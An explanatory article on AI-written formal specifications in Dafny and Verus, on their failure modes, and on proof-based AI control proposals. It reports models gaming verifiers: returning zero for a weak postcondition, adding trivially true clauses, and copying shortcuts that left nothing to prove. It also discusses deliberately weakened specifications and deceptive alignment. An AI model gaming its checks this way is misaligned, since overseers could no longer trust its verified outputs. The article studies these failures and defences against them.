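# Untrusted AI systems writing the specifications their own outputs are checked against

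## Why a proof is only as good as its specification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer program meets a precise written specification. A proof covers every input, whereas testing covers only a sample. Tony Hoare, Edsger Dijkstra and others began developing the underlying logical methods in the 1960s, and engineers have since applied them to an operating system kernel, a C compiler and several cryptographic libraries. Formal verification never became routine, mostly because it takes so much labour. Published projects often need between three and ten lines of proof for every line of code, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026).

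Large language models have begun to write programs together with proofs, and increasingly they also write the specification that the proof is about. When a model writes all three, the proof shows that the program meets the model's own specification, but not that either one matches what a person wanted.

A *requirement* is a statement in ordinary language of what a program should do, such as "sort this list". A *specification* is a machine-readable statement of what the program must guarantee, and it usually has two parts. The *precondition* states what must be true of the input before the program runs; for any other input, the specification guarantees nothing. The *postcondition* states what must be true of the output when the program finishes. A *proof* is a step-by-step argument that every input meeting the precondition leads to an output meeting the postcondition, and a *verifier* is a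 tool that tries to establish this. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes preconditions after `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`, and Dafny passes the resulting formulas to an automatic solver. Verus does similar work for Rust programs, and Frama-C for C programs.

### A sort that returns an empty list

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, use sorting to show how a proof can succeed and mean very little. In Dafny the example looks like this:

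```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

A Dafny method is meant to sort the list `a` and return the result as `b`. Its postcondition requires that whenever position `i` comes before position `j` in `b`, the item at `i` is no larger than the item at `j`. Plenty of people would define "sorted" this way. To verify the method, Dafny must prove that the postcondition holds for every possible `a`. The method body sets `b` to the empty list. An empty list has no pairs of positions that could violate the postcondition, so Dafny correctly accepts the method even though it is useless.

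The specification doesn't link the output to the input. In Dafny the usual fix is to add a second line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires `b` to contain the same items as `a`, each the same number of times. Dafny then rejects the empty list. The line needs some care, because the similar-sounding requirement that every item of `a` occurs in `b`, and vice versa, would allow `[1, 3]` as the output for `[3, 1, 3]`. Also requiring the two lists to have the same length would still allow `[1, 1, 3]`.

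Dafny can't warn about any of this because, as Amster and colleagues point out, the verifier never receives the natural-language requirement, such as "sort this list". Its result depends only on the specification, the program and the proof.

### The outputs a specification allows

The example suggests a way to be exact about how much a specification demands, which is to ask what outputs it would let through. The definitions here come from Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, who built a tool for certifying how tightly a specification constrains a program. Take a specification S with precondition P and postcondition Q. For an input x, let

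A_S(x) = the set of all outputs y for which Q(x, y) holds.

With only the ordering line, A_S([3, 1]) contains `[1, 3]`, the empty list, `[5]`, `[0, 0, 0]` and infinitely many others. Adding the `multiset` line leaves only `[1, 3]`. A proof that a program M meets S shows that M(x) is a member of A_S(x) for every input x that P admits, regardless of which member it is.

Silva and colleagues restrict themselves to deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, and sort specifications by the size of this set:

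- S is *strong* if at least one input meets P, and A_S(x) has exactly one member for every input that does.
- S is *weak* if A_S(x) has more than one member for some input that meets P.
- S is *vacuous* if no input meets P.
- S is *infeasible* if A_S(x) is empty for some input that meets P.

Each can be shown in two lines with a simpler task than sorting. The requirement is to return the absolute value of a whole number `x`, and `r` is the result.

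```
// strong
requires true
ensures  r >= 0 && (r == x || r == -x)

// weak
requires true
ensures  r >= 0

// vacuous
requires x < 0 && x > 0
ensures  r == 17

// infeasible
requires true
ensures  r > 0 && (r == x || r == -x)
```

Only the absolute value satisfies the strong version, while a program that always returns 0 satisfies the weak one. Every program satisfies the vacuous one, because it covers only numbers that are both below and above zero, and there are none. The infeasible version differs from the strong one by a single character and can be met for every number except 0, where the result would have to be both greater than zero and equal to zero. No terminating program can meet it, including the correct one, and a programmer who gets Dafny's error message may well look for a bug in the code rather than the specification.

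People also use "vacuous" more loosely. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training models to write specifications, counts `ensures true`, which allows every output, as vacuous along with `requires false`, which admits no input. Neither constrains the program. This wider sense is more useful for judging AI-written specifications.

A specification can be weak in the formal sense without being faulty. Suppose a program must return some position at which a given value occurs in a list. For the value 7 and the list `[7, 7]`, both positions are correct, so a good specification allows both, and it counts as weak under the formal definition. A strong specification of the same task, such as one that requires the first position, would reject correct programs. When a task has only one right answer, a weak specification is faulty, because it accepts outputs that it should reject.

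### Strong and still wrong

Checking that a specification is strong does not show that it is faithful, because strength is a property of the specification alone, while faithfulness is a relation between the specification and the requirement. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a *faithful* specification as one that allows exactly the behaviour the requirement allows. If A_R(x) and A_S(x) are the outputs that the requirement and the specification allow for input x, a faithful specification covers the same inputs as the requirement and has A_S(x) = A_R(x) for each of them. The definition of a strong specification does not include A_R, so strength can be checked without knowing what the program is for.

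Amster and colleagues have a neat instance. The requirement is to remove the front element from an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. The specification is:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures  a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

A slice in Dafny includes its start position and excludes its end position, so this specification keeps everything except the *last* element. The specification is strong, since it completely determines the contents of `c` for every non-empty array, and it looks as expected, but it describes the wrong operation. The right and wrong operations give the same result on `[5]` or `[7, 7, 7]`, so a careless test would miss the difference.

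A narrow precondition can produce the same outcome less visibly. A specification for absolute value might combine `requires x >= 0` with `ensures r == x`. It then allows only the correct output for each admitted input. This is true because the precondition excludes negative numbers, the only inputs that absolute value changes, so a program that returns its input unchanged passes.

Wang and colleagues add another kind of wrong specification, which a model can write when it looks at the program. A *misled* specification describes what a faulty program does instead of what it is required to do. Suppose a program meant to compute absolute values is `r := x`, which is wrong for every negative number. A model reads this program and writes `ensures r == x` for all inputs. This specification is strong, but it repeats the program, so the proof is immediate and the bug goes undetected. The weak specification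 `ensures r >= 0` would have caught the bug, because the program returns -3 for -3. The misled specification would also make the verifier reject a corrected program, since a correct absolute value function violates `r == x`.

Wang and colleagues treat a passing verdict as ambiguous whenever the program's correctness is unknown. A faithful specification should pass a correct program and fail an incorrect one. If an incorrect program passes, the specification was either too weak to expose the fault or contained the same fault. A failing verdict is also ambiguous, since an infeasible specification fails every program and a verifier can run out of time on a true statement.

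### Error, pressure and deceit

An AI system could write a wrong specification because it made a mistake, because its training or task pushed it towards a passing verdict, or because it meant to mislead whoever relied on the result.

Examples of mistaken model-written specifications are easy to find. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reproduces one in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly named Coq. The task was to return the first of the longest strings in a list. The model's specification compiled, but it required every position that holds the result to come no later than every position that holds a string of maximal length. For the list `["a", "a"]`, the result has to be "a", which sits at positions 0 and 1, and position 1 comes after position 0. No answer satisfies the specification, so it is infeasible, and a more powerful prover would not help.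 *AutoFraming* (2026) gives an example of a specification that is too weak. Frama-C reports a full proof for a model's specification of the C function `parse_value`, although the specification captures only part of what the function should do. Methods that generate specifications this way tend to leave out conditions on memory, such as the condition that two regions must not overlap.

Training a model to satisfy specifications can teach it to exploit their weaknesses, as an experiment in Tan's MIT thesis shows. Tan used reinforcement learning to train an open model to complete Dafny programs for given specifications, with a reward that depended mainly on whether Dafny accepted the result. The mean reward on validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read some of the programs and found what the thesis calls *specification hacking*. In a task named Cowbell Packing, the postcondition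 required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned zero. Other tasks included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan inspected only five validation tasks, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from specification hacking.

The model in that experiment could only use the weak specifications it happened to receive. A model that writes its own can make them weak, and people who train such models plan for this. *SpecRL* gives zero reward to `ensures true` and `requires false`, because otherwise an empty specification that verifies could score higher than a serious attempt that fails, and the model would learn to write empty ones. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a stricter guard for a setting in which the model is given a specification and must not change it. An audit recovers the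 specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original. A program that verifies only because the model weakened the specification ranks below a partial proof that leaves the specification unchanged. This guard can't be used when the model writes the specification from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with.

The concern that an AI system might deliberately write a flawed specification rests more on argument than on examples. A system that wanted a harmful program to pass could write a specification that doesn't exclude the harm, then supply a valid proof that the program meets it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses the general worry that a system might act to subvert its evaluation, for instance by recognising when it is in a test. This is usually called *deceptive alignment*, and the paper describes it as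 something that testing struggles to rule out.

The verifier's verdict depends only on the text it checks. Suppose three systems each write `ensures r >= 0` for the absolute value, one through carelessness, one because short postconditions had earned it reward, and one to let a bad program through. The file doesn't record the motive, so Dafny receives the same text and gives the same answer each time.

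The cause of a specification error matters when designing a check. Honest mistakes can make a specification either too weak or infeasible, and infeasible specifications show up as failed proofs. A model that keeps revising until the verifier accepts will discard its infeasible specifications and keep its weak ones, even if every individual mistake was innocent. A deliberate gap would probably be wherever its author expected nobody to look. A check that catches most honest mistakes may therefore do much worse against a system that has learned, or decided, to get past it.

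### Running only what carries a proof

This matters beyond software engineering because proofs have become part of a plan for controlling advanced AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware should run only software that carries a machine-checkable proof that it meets a safety specification. Under this proposal, AI systems may write the software and the proof, but not the proof checker.

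The plan is attractive because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is quick and mechanical. Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, has a checker that is about 300 lines of Python, short enough for people to inspect. If the checker is sound, even a very intelligent and hostile author can't get it to accept a proof of something false.

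Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into discovering an algorithm, creating the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. A proof checker can verify the last step, so we don't have to trust the AI that wrote the code and the proof. But the checker can't test whether the specification itself is right.

A reader of Bayesian Investor's *provably safe ai* (2023), a blog review of the proposal, illustrated this point with an example from avionics, the electronics and software that help fly an aircraft. Someone wants a guarantee that nobody can fly a certain plane into a building. One AI turns that sentence into a formal specification. A second AI writes the avionics software and a proof that it meets the specification. The checker accepts the proof, and the software goes into the plane. People don't need to trust the second AI, because the checker verified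 its work, but they do need to trust the first, because nothing checked its specification. If the specification covers only the buildings on an old map, the software may steer the plane into a new one even though the proof is valid. The specification might also contain so much mathematics that people could no more read it than a neural network's weights.

The direct reply is that humans are supposed to write the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep that step "in the hands of humans", with AI assistance to make sure it covers every desirable property. Tegmark's later talk *Provably Safe AI* divides the work the same way: a person writes the formal specification, an AI writes the code and the proof, and a small program checks the proof. Another form of the reply is to base specifications on rules that people already follow. A first set could formalize the detailed safety rules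 of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. People could also write some conditions once and apply them to all software, for example that a program never reads outside its allotted memory and never exposes private data.

This is a reasonable answer to the avionics example as stated, and for some properties it may be enough. Tegmark and Omohundro think it quite easy to specify formally that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. But the answer assumes that the rule can be translated accurately into logic. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, acknowledge that this is hard for a word like "harm", which has no agreed definition. One can substitute something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but they warn that such substitutes can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises against them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A rule about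 the physical world also needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The sorting specification didn't need one because it concerned only an input and an output. A proof that "this plane never hits a building" holds only as far as its model of aircraft, air and buildings is accurate.

Reusable general conditions avoid much of that difficulty because they require less. The sorting function that returns an empty list would pass every condition of this type, since it reads nothing outside its memory, exposes no private data and finishes promptly. Defenders of the proposal can accept that because they mainly want to exclude the worst outcomes. The proof then guarantees that the software avoids the listed disasters, but not that it does its job.

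The reply also assumes that people can keep up. Tan recalls that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to check a frontier result in mathematics by computer, a team of experts needed a month just to *state* the key intermediate theorem formally. Bayesian Investor accepts human-written specifications for AI near the human level but expects that AI would have to write them not long afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues already allow for this in their scale of specifications, which runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. At level 5, AI composes specifications from parts and people audit every part. This ranks above hand-written specifications of limited properties, at level 3, and below comprehensive hand-written ones, at level 6. People at level 5 read specifications instead of writing them, so safety depends on how well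 human review works.

Finally, the reply assumes the supplied specifications are good. In his talk, Tegmark reports that AI successfully wrote code and proof for a given specification in 27% of cases in Lean, another proof assistant, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. Those rates count proofs against whatever specification came with the task. Tan later had a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, grade the 2,334 Dafny tasks in Vericoding, a benchmark for this kind of work. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks whose specifications seemed reasonably faithful, did not give away too much of the solution and were not trivial. The number of unfaithful specifications among the other 1,185 is uncertain, because a task could be dropped on any of these grounds and the grader was itself an AI.

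## Specification errors in software verified by people

People wrote faulty specifications long before language models did. Many of these people were experts in formal verification who wanted the specification to be right, so their record is a fair baseline for judging models.

### Properties that hold because nothing happens

Hardware engineers often use a form of verification called *model checking*. A tool explores every state that a design can reach and decides whether a given property always holds. Take an arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared connection. An obvious property to check is that every request is eventually granted. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, this is

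G (request → F grant)

where G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if ... then".

An if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. If no request ever occurs, the property holds at every moment and the model checker reports a pass, even for an arbiter with no circuitry for granting anything. An engineer could cause this by mistyping a signal name, or by modelling the arbiter's surroundings so that no component ever requests the connection.

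The specification for absolute value was vacuous for any program because its precondition was impossible. The arbiter property is sensible and becomes vacuous only with a design in which requests never occur, so reading the property alone won't reveal the problem.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published a test for this in 2001. Take a property that has passed, replace one part of it with whatever makes the property hardest to satisfy, and run the model checker again. If the property still passes, the replaced part had no effect on the verdict. In the arbiter's case, replacing "F grant" with "false" gives

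G (request → false)

which means that no request ever occurs. If this passes too, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker produces a run in which a request does occur, and because the original property holds, a grant must follow it. Engineers can inspect that run, known as an *interesting witness*, to see the property doing some work.

Kupferman and Vardi (2003), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, made the test stricter by checking whether every part of the property affects the verdict. The test replaces a part with "false" if making it true helps satisfy the property, and with "true" if making it true makes the property harder to satisfy. In the arbiter property, replacing "request" with "true" produces the requirement that grants keep coming forever, whether or not there are requests.

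Some good arbiters meet that demand, for instance one that offers the connection to each component in rotation. The stricter test would call the original property vacuous for such an arbiter, even though nothing is wrong with the property. Ben-David and Kupferman observe in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many vacuity warnings highly informative and others meaningless, and that nobody had a formal way to rank them. When a tool gives a vacuity warning, someone still has to examine the property and decide whether it is faulty.

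Vacuity has also let a real fault into deployed software. In January 2022, Notional Finance found that attackers could spend the same funds twice through a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract had been proved to meet its specification. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports that part of this specification was vacuous, so the proof would succeed even for a faulty program, and that people who inspected the contract by hand had missed the fault.

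### Seven lines in IronFleet

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three distributed research systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several machines, which must stay consistent even when some crash or the network loses messages. IronFleet used Dafny for its proofs, and Verdi and Chapar used Coq, now called Rocq. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote tests, and disrupted the network and file system. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and clients, three were in verification tools, and two were in specifications.

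The better-known specification bug is in IronFleet. Its library keeps copies of a service on several machines so that the service survives if some fail. Suppose the service is a counter and a client sends the request "add one". The servers may receive this request twice, because networks sometimes deliver a packet twice and a client that gets no reply sends its request again. If the servers treat the repeat as a new request, the counter goes up by two. Such libraries usually give each client's requests sequence numbers so that servers can recognise repeats and carry out each request exactly once.

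IronFleet's program recognised repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines of the program, and the altered program still verified. They then combined the library's specification with that of a simple counter and used Dafny to prove that a single operation could leave the counter in any state.

The developers agreed that the specification did not guarantee exactly-once execution but did not consider this a bug. The specification was meant to guarantee *linearizability*, which roughly means that the copies behave like one server handling one request at a time. In their view, linearizability does not include exactly-once execution, and the service running on top of the library could filter out repeated requests itself. They had known about the omission and responded by adding a comment to the source code.

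The two groups agreed about what the specification allowed but disagreed about what it should have required. Fonseca and colleagues seem to be right in practice, because applications generally expect such a library to handle repeats. They admit that the omission was not obvious to them at first either. The weak specification would have allowed a bug here, but the program that the developers released handled repeats correctly.

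Chapar's specification bug was a simple mistake in an example program. One client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded". A second client reads the post and, if it finds that word, fetches the photo. The program should then have checked that the photo wasn't empty, but it checked the post instead, which couldn't be empty because the client had just read "Uploaded" in it. Changing one variable name fixed the check.

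None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on a search that included protocol bugs. One year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The researchers warn against comparing the raw counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Still, the proofs seem to have worked for the parts they covered.

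The proof of CompCert, a verified C compiler, relies on a formal model of what each processor instruction does. According to Silva and colleagues, the model for PowerPC processors did not limit the size of a number that has to fit in a 16-bit field inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with a number too large for the field, despite its proof. The damage was small because the assembler, which runs after the compiler, rejected the instruction.

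### Testing the specification itself

Fonseca and colleagues found their two specification bugs mostly by hand. Developers had long defended checking specifications by hand, arguing that a specification is much shorter than the program and proof, so people can read it carefully. Goldweber and colleagues thought careful reading wasn't enough, so they built IronSpec, a set of tools for Dafny that offers three ways to test a specification.

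The least demanding of these is a sanity checker of about 300 lines of code that never runs the verifier. It checks which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention. It raises a high-severity warning if no postcondition depends on any input or none constrains any output, and a medium-severity warning if the postconditions constrain only part of the output. The sorting specification that accepts an empty list gets a high-severity warning because its only postcondition never mentions the input list.

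A *spec-testing proof* resembles an ordinary software test, except that it tests the specification and needs no program. The tester picks a concrete input and output and states whether the specification should accept the pair. Here `SortSpec` stands for the sorting specification, and `!` means "not":

```
lemma RejectsMissingItem(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>)
  requires a == [42, 1, 500]
  requires b == [42, 500]
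  ensures  !SortSpec(a, b)
{ }
```

A lemma is a statement for Dafny to prove. This one states that the specification rejects `[42, 500]` as the sorted form of `[42, 1, 500]`, because the 1 is missing. Dafny fails to prove it when the specification requires only that the output be in order. That failure could mean that the specification is wrong or just that the proof needs more detail, so the tester removes the `!` and runs Dafny again. This time the proof succeeds, which confirms that the specification accepts the bad output. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of these proofs for small specifications with planted errors and caught every error. Only 21 of the proofs needed extra hints for Dafny, at an average of 1.7 lines each.

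IronSpec's third method needs a program that already has a proof. It makes small changes to the specification, which reverses the more common practice of changing the program, and checks whether the unchanged program still verifies. Suppose a program should return the larger of `a` and `b`, and someone has written:

```
ensures r >= a || r >= b
```

The symbol `||` means "or", so for the inputs 3 and 7 the specification accepts 3 as an output. Changing "or" to "and" gives a stricter specification. A correct program meets that one too, so it evidently does something the original didn't require. The tester looks at the outputs that the original accepts and the stricter version rejects, such as 3, and decides whether the specification should allow them. IronSpec discards changes that make the specification vacuous, and changes that leave it equivalent or weaker, because the old proof already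 covers those.

Goldweber and colleagues applied IronSpec to six open-source systems with Dafny proofs and found ten specification bugs, at least one in each system. The developers confirmed all ten.

| System | Bugs | What was wrong | What gave the first hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logical formulas | 2 | One postcondition let the program ignore its input | Sanity checker |
| Eth2.0, a formal specification of the Ethereum blockchain | 1 | Parts of an output could take any value | Sanity checker |
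| AWS Encryption SDK, Amazon's encryption library | 2 | Encryption and decryption could return a single zero byte for any input | Sanity checker |
| QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on blocks in a blockchain | 3 | The model of an attacker was wrong, and so was a function that creates blocks | Spec-testing proofs |
| Distributed Validator, which splits an Ethereum validator's work among machines | 1 | The model of an attacker left too open which attestations (signed votes) it could create | Changed specifications |
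| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | Two operations could always return an error | Changed specifications |

QBFT has to work even when some of the participating computers are malicious, so its proof depends on a model of what a malicious computer can do. This model let an attacker copy signed approvals from only some types of message, although a real attacker could copy them from any message it received. The model also wrongly let the attacker use approvals it had never received from honest computers, which amounts to forging signatures. The specification of the function that creates new blocks was so loose that even an honest computer could propose a block with a full set of approvals already attached.

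The original proof succeeded only because the restriction on copying hid the effect of the other errors. When Goldweber and colleagues removed the restriction, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a run in which the protocol violated its safety property. Checking only whether a postcondition is strong enough would have missed this problem, because it was in the assumptions about the attacker.

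Finding the daisy-nfsd bug with IronSpec took one or two hours, and writing a full set of spec-testing proofs for the two largest systems took several days. Of the 61 changed specifications that survived all the filters, 13 pointed to weaknesses that turned out to be intended. Someone who understands the system has to judge each time whether a weakness is intended.

The method of changing the specification can also miss mistakes that the program and the specification share, because it only finds things that the program does and the specification doesn't require. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge this but consider such cases rare. They should be less rare when one model writes both. A misled specification is one such case, since it is copied from a faulty program.

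### How far the comparison with AI goes

None of these studies gives a general error rate for human specifications. Fonseca and colleagues chose three systems and Goldweber and colleagues chose six, and both groups were looking for problems. Feng and Sergey (2026) come closest to a rate in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*. They ran automatically generated tests against specifications in widely cited benchmarks, and around 10% of the published, human-written ones appeared to require too little. A model that made this error 10% of the time would do about as well as the people who wrote those benchmarks. However, benchmark tasks are mostly small, so the figure may not transfer to a file server or a consensus protocol.

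People also overrate specifications they read. Human annotators had labelled each specification in Dafny-Synthesis, a benchmark of 218 Dafny methods, as strong or weak. Silva and colleagues showed that 20 of the labels were wrong, and in 19 of those cases the annotators had called a weak specification strong.

AI systems also tend to write specifications that require too little. Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods, writes in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* that almost every AI-written specification he sees states weak properties where the task needs strong ones. IronSpec's tools should work on AI-written specifications too, because a postcondition that never mentions the input is suspicious whoever wrote it.

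The developers' motives carry over less well to AI systems. IronFleet's developers wrote code to catch repeated requests although their specification did not require it, because they cared about having a working system as well as a proof. This probably explains why so many of the specification bugs in these studies accompanied correct programs. A model trained with the verifier's verdict as its reward has no such reason to do more than the specification requires, as Tan's experiment showed. Under that kind of training, a weak specification that would have been harmless in IronFleet could quickly lead to a faulty program.

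Verification also offers some protection when people make their mistakes separately. Fonseca and colleagues point out that verified code can violate a verified property only if the developers make one mistake in the program and another in the specification or verifier, and the two mistakes "have to match". If a programmer forgets to handle repeated requests but the specification covers them, the verifier will usually report an error. If one model misreads the requirement and writes both the program and the specification from that misreading, the mistakes will match.

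Confidence in human proofs rests partly on the honesty of the people who wrote them. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug found in Coq every year. They are not very worried about this for CompCert, because they assume its designers would not deliberately exploit such a bug to prove something false, and doing so by accident without anyone noticing seems very unlikely. That assumption is reasonable for CompCert's designers but harder to make about a model that was rewarded in training for every pass, however it came about. For example, IronFleet's build tool had a bug that made it report success whenever the underlying prover crashed, even for a program that asserted something false. Fonseca and colleagues found it only because another bug happened to crash the prover, but a model in training could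 trigger the same crash by chance and be rewarded for repeating it.

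## Models trained to satisfy a verifier: AlphaVerus, Re:Form and SpecRL

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A verifier is an attractive source of rewards because it checks answers automatically and almost never accepts a false proof. Rewarding every answer it accepts can work when someone else supplies a good specification, but favours weak specifications when the model writes them itself.

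### Three postconditions for one program

This Dafny method finds the largest item in a non-empty list:

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  m := a[0];
  var i: nat := 1;
  while i < |a| {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The program is correct, and the model only has to add a postcondition and whatever Dafny needs to prove it. Dafny can't run the loop on every possible list, so it relies on *loop invariants*, statements that are true before the loop starts and remain true after each pass. Finding them is often the hard part of a proof.

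With `ensures true`, the model has nothing to find. Dafny checks without help that the loop ends and never reads past the end of the list. A partial postcondition might require that no item is larger than `m`:

```
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
```

Proving this specification requires two loop invariants, `i <= |a|` and a version of the postcondition that covers only the items examined so far. The exact specification adds `ensures m in a`, which requires `m` to be one of the items, and proving it requires `m in a` as a third invariant.

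Suppose the model gets each invariant right half the time, independently of the others, and receives a reward of 1 if Dafny accepts the answer and 0 otherwise.

| Postcondition | Invariants needed | Outputs allowed for `[3, 1, 4, 1, 5]` | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | 0 | Every integer | 1 |
| No item is larger than `m` | 2 | 5 and everything above it | 1/4 |
| The same, and `m` is an item | 3 | 5 | 1/8 |

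The numbers are invented, but their order isn't arbitrary, because any program that meets the exact postcondition also meets the other two. Weakening a postcondition therefore never makes a provable claim false, and neither does narrowing a precondition.

Training then amplifies the difference. A common algorithm for this work, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same task and compares them with each other. An answer with reward r gets the *advantage*

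(r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Take a group of four in which the `true` and partial answers verify and two attempts at the exact specification fail. The first pair get an advantage of +1 and the failed attempts get −1. The model learns to stop attempting the exact specification, although it was the only one worth having.

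In a program with several methods, a weak specification for one method can make another method's proof fail. When one method calls another, Dafny verifies the caller using only the called method's specification, not its code. If the specification of `Max` is just `ensures true`, Dafny can prove nothing about its result when verifying the caller. This discourages weak specifications only when the caller's own specification is nontrivial. The outermost method has no caller, so its specification can be weak without making another proof fail.

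### AlphaVerus: attacking a specification with trivial programs

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) ran into this problem in *AlphaVerus* while trying to collect examples of verified Rust code, which hardly existed. They used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to translate 562 Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus. Accepted translations go into later prompts as examples, which selects for whatever gets accepted much as training would, although the model's weights never change and so it isn't strictly being trained.

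In each round the model writes 256 candidate translations of a program. If Verus accepts none of them, a tree search takes the candidates that at least have valid syntax, shows the model the error messages and asks for repairs. The search favours candidates with a high score on

(verified functions − 0.1 × errors − 0.03 × warnings) / all functions

and continues until a candidate verifies or the search reaches its depth limit.

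Translations that verify then go through three filters. Simple text rules reject trivial preconditions and language features that switch off the proof. A language model compares the translated specification with the Dafny original several times, and the system drops the translation if the model finds a mismatch in enough of the comparisons.

The remaining filter, the *exploit model*, is the most original. It is a language model that receives the new specification and tries 32 times to satisfy it with a trivial program, usually a few lines that return a constant. If Verus accepts any of these programs, the system discards the specification. The exploit model's prompt includes the example of a function that should compute a power of two but has the postcondition `result == result`. The sorting specification that allowed an empty list would fail this test too.

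The partial postcondition for `Max` should also fail it, at least in Rust. A 32-bit integer in Rust has a maximum value, and a program that always returns that value satisfies "no item is larger than `m`". Dafny's integers have no upper limit, so no constant would work and the exploit model would have to write a less trivial program.

Successful exploits become examples for the exploit model, so it can improve along with the translator. The final collection contained 247 translated programs and 579 pairs, each consisting of a specification and a trivial program that satisfied it.

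Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the loop on 100 programs without the filters. The model appeared to translate a large share of them, but most of these translations used a shortcut that left Verus with nothing to prove. The shortcut first appeared in a single program, which became an example in the prompt. Later translations copied the shortcut, and the number of genuine translations levelled off. When the researchers blocked it, the model found others, including trivial specifications and small gaps in translated ones. Because the researchers removed all the filters at once, this run doesn't show how much the exploit model contributes by itself.

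The filters also let through at least one specification that is strong but wrong. The Dafny original defines a sequence that starts at 0. At step n it subtracts n if the previous value is greater than n, and otherwise adds n, which gives 0, 1, 3, 6, 2. The translated postcondition requires n(n + 1)/2, which gives 0, 1, 3, 6, 10. The model's program computes the same formula, so Verus accepts it, and *AlphaVerus* prints the result in its appendix as an example translation. A trivial program that returns a constant can't expose this error, because the specification allows only one output for each input, but the comparison with the original should have caught it.

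The collected examples were still useful. With them in its prompt and the same repair search, the Llama model solved 32.9% of the tasks in a Verus version of HumanEval, a standard set of small programming problems, compared with 11.8% for the model alone. But people wrote the specifications for those tasks, so the gain is in writing programs and proofs.

### Re:Form: comparing a specification with a reference

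*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained the weights of models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a Dafny program without its specification and had to write the specification and the invariants. Most of the paper's 20,000 programs were Python functions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated into Dafny. Claude had also written a reference specification for each.

Their simplest reward was based on valid syntax and passing Dafny's verifier. Models trained with it left out clauses that were hard to prove and added trivially true ones, such as `ensures "abc" == "abc"` and `ensures 11 > 10`.

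Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. Write P and Q for the reference's precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ for the model's. Dafny has to prove two implications:

- P ⇒ P′, so the new specification covers every input that the reference covers.
- P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q), so on those inputs the new postcondition allows nothing that the reference forbids.

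This is the *subset check*. If the reference for `Max` is the partial postcondition, the exact postcondition passes, but `ensures true` fails because it allows outputs smaller than some item in the list.

The table gives the results on 512 programs held out of training. "Strong enough" means at least as strong as the reference.

| Parameters | Verified, verdict only | Strong enough, verdict only | Verified, with subset reward | Strong enough, with subset reward |
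|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 92.8% | 20.7% | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 86.0% | 27.0% | 72.4% | 40.4% |
| 3 billion | 85.2% | 30.7% | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 30.7% | 78.1% | 49.8% |
| 14 billion | 92.6% | 37.3% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Before reinforcement learning, 62.9% of the largest model's programs passed the verifier, and 34.2% had specifications that were strong enough. Rewarding only the verdict raised the first figure by almost 30 points and the second by 3. For the smallest model, the gains were 59 points and less than 3. Nearly all the apparent progress came from specifications that fell short of the reference. The subset reward lowered the largest model's share of verified programs by about 7 points and raised its share with strong enough specifications by 18.

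Yan and colleagues then examined 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the subset reward. They classed 60 as weak specifications, which were nontrivial but required too little, and 51 as specifications that Dafny couldn't verify. They classed only 4 as trivial, three of them `ensures true`, so outright cheating had become rare.

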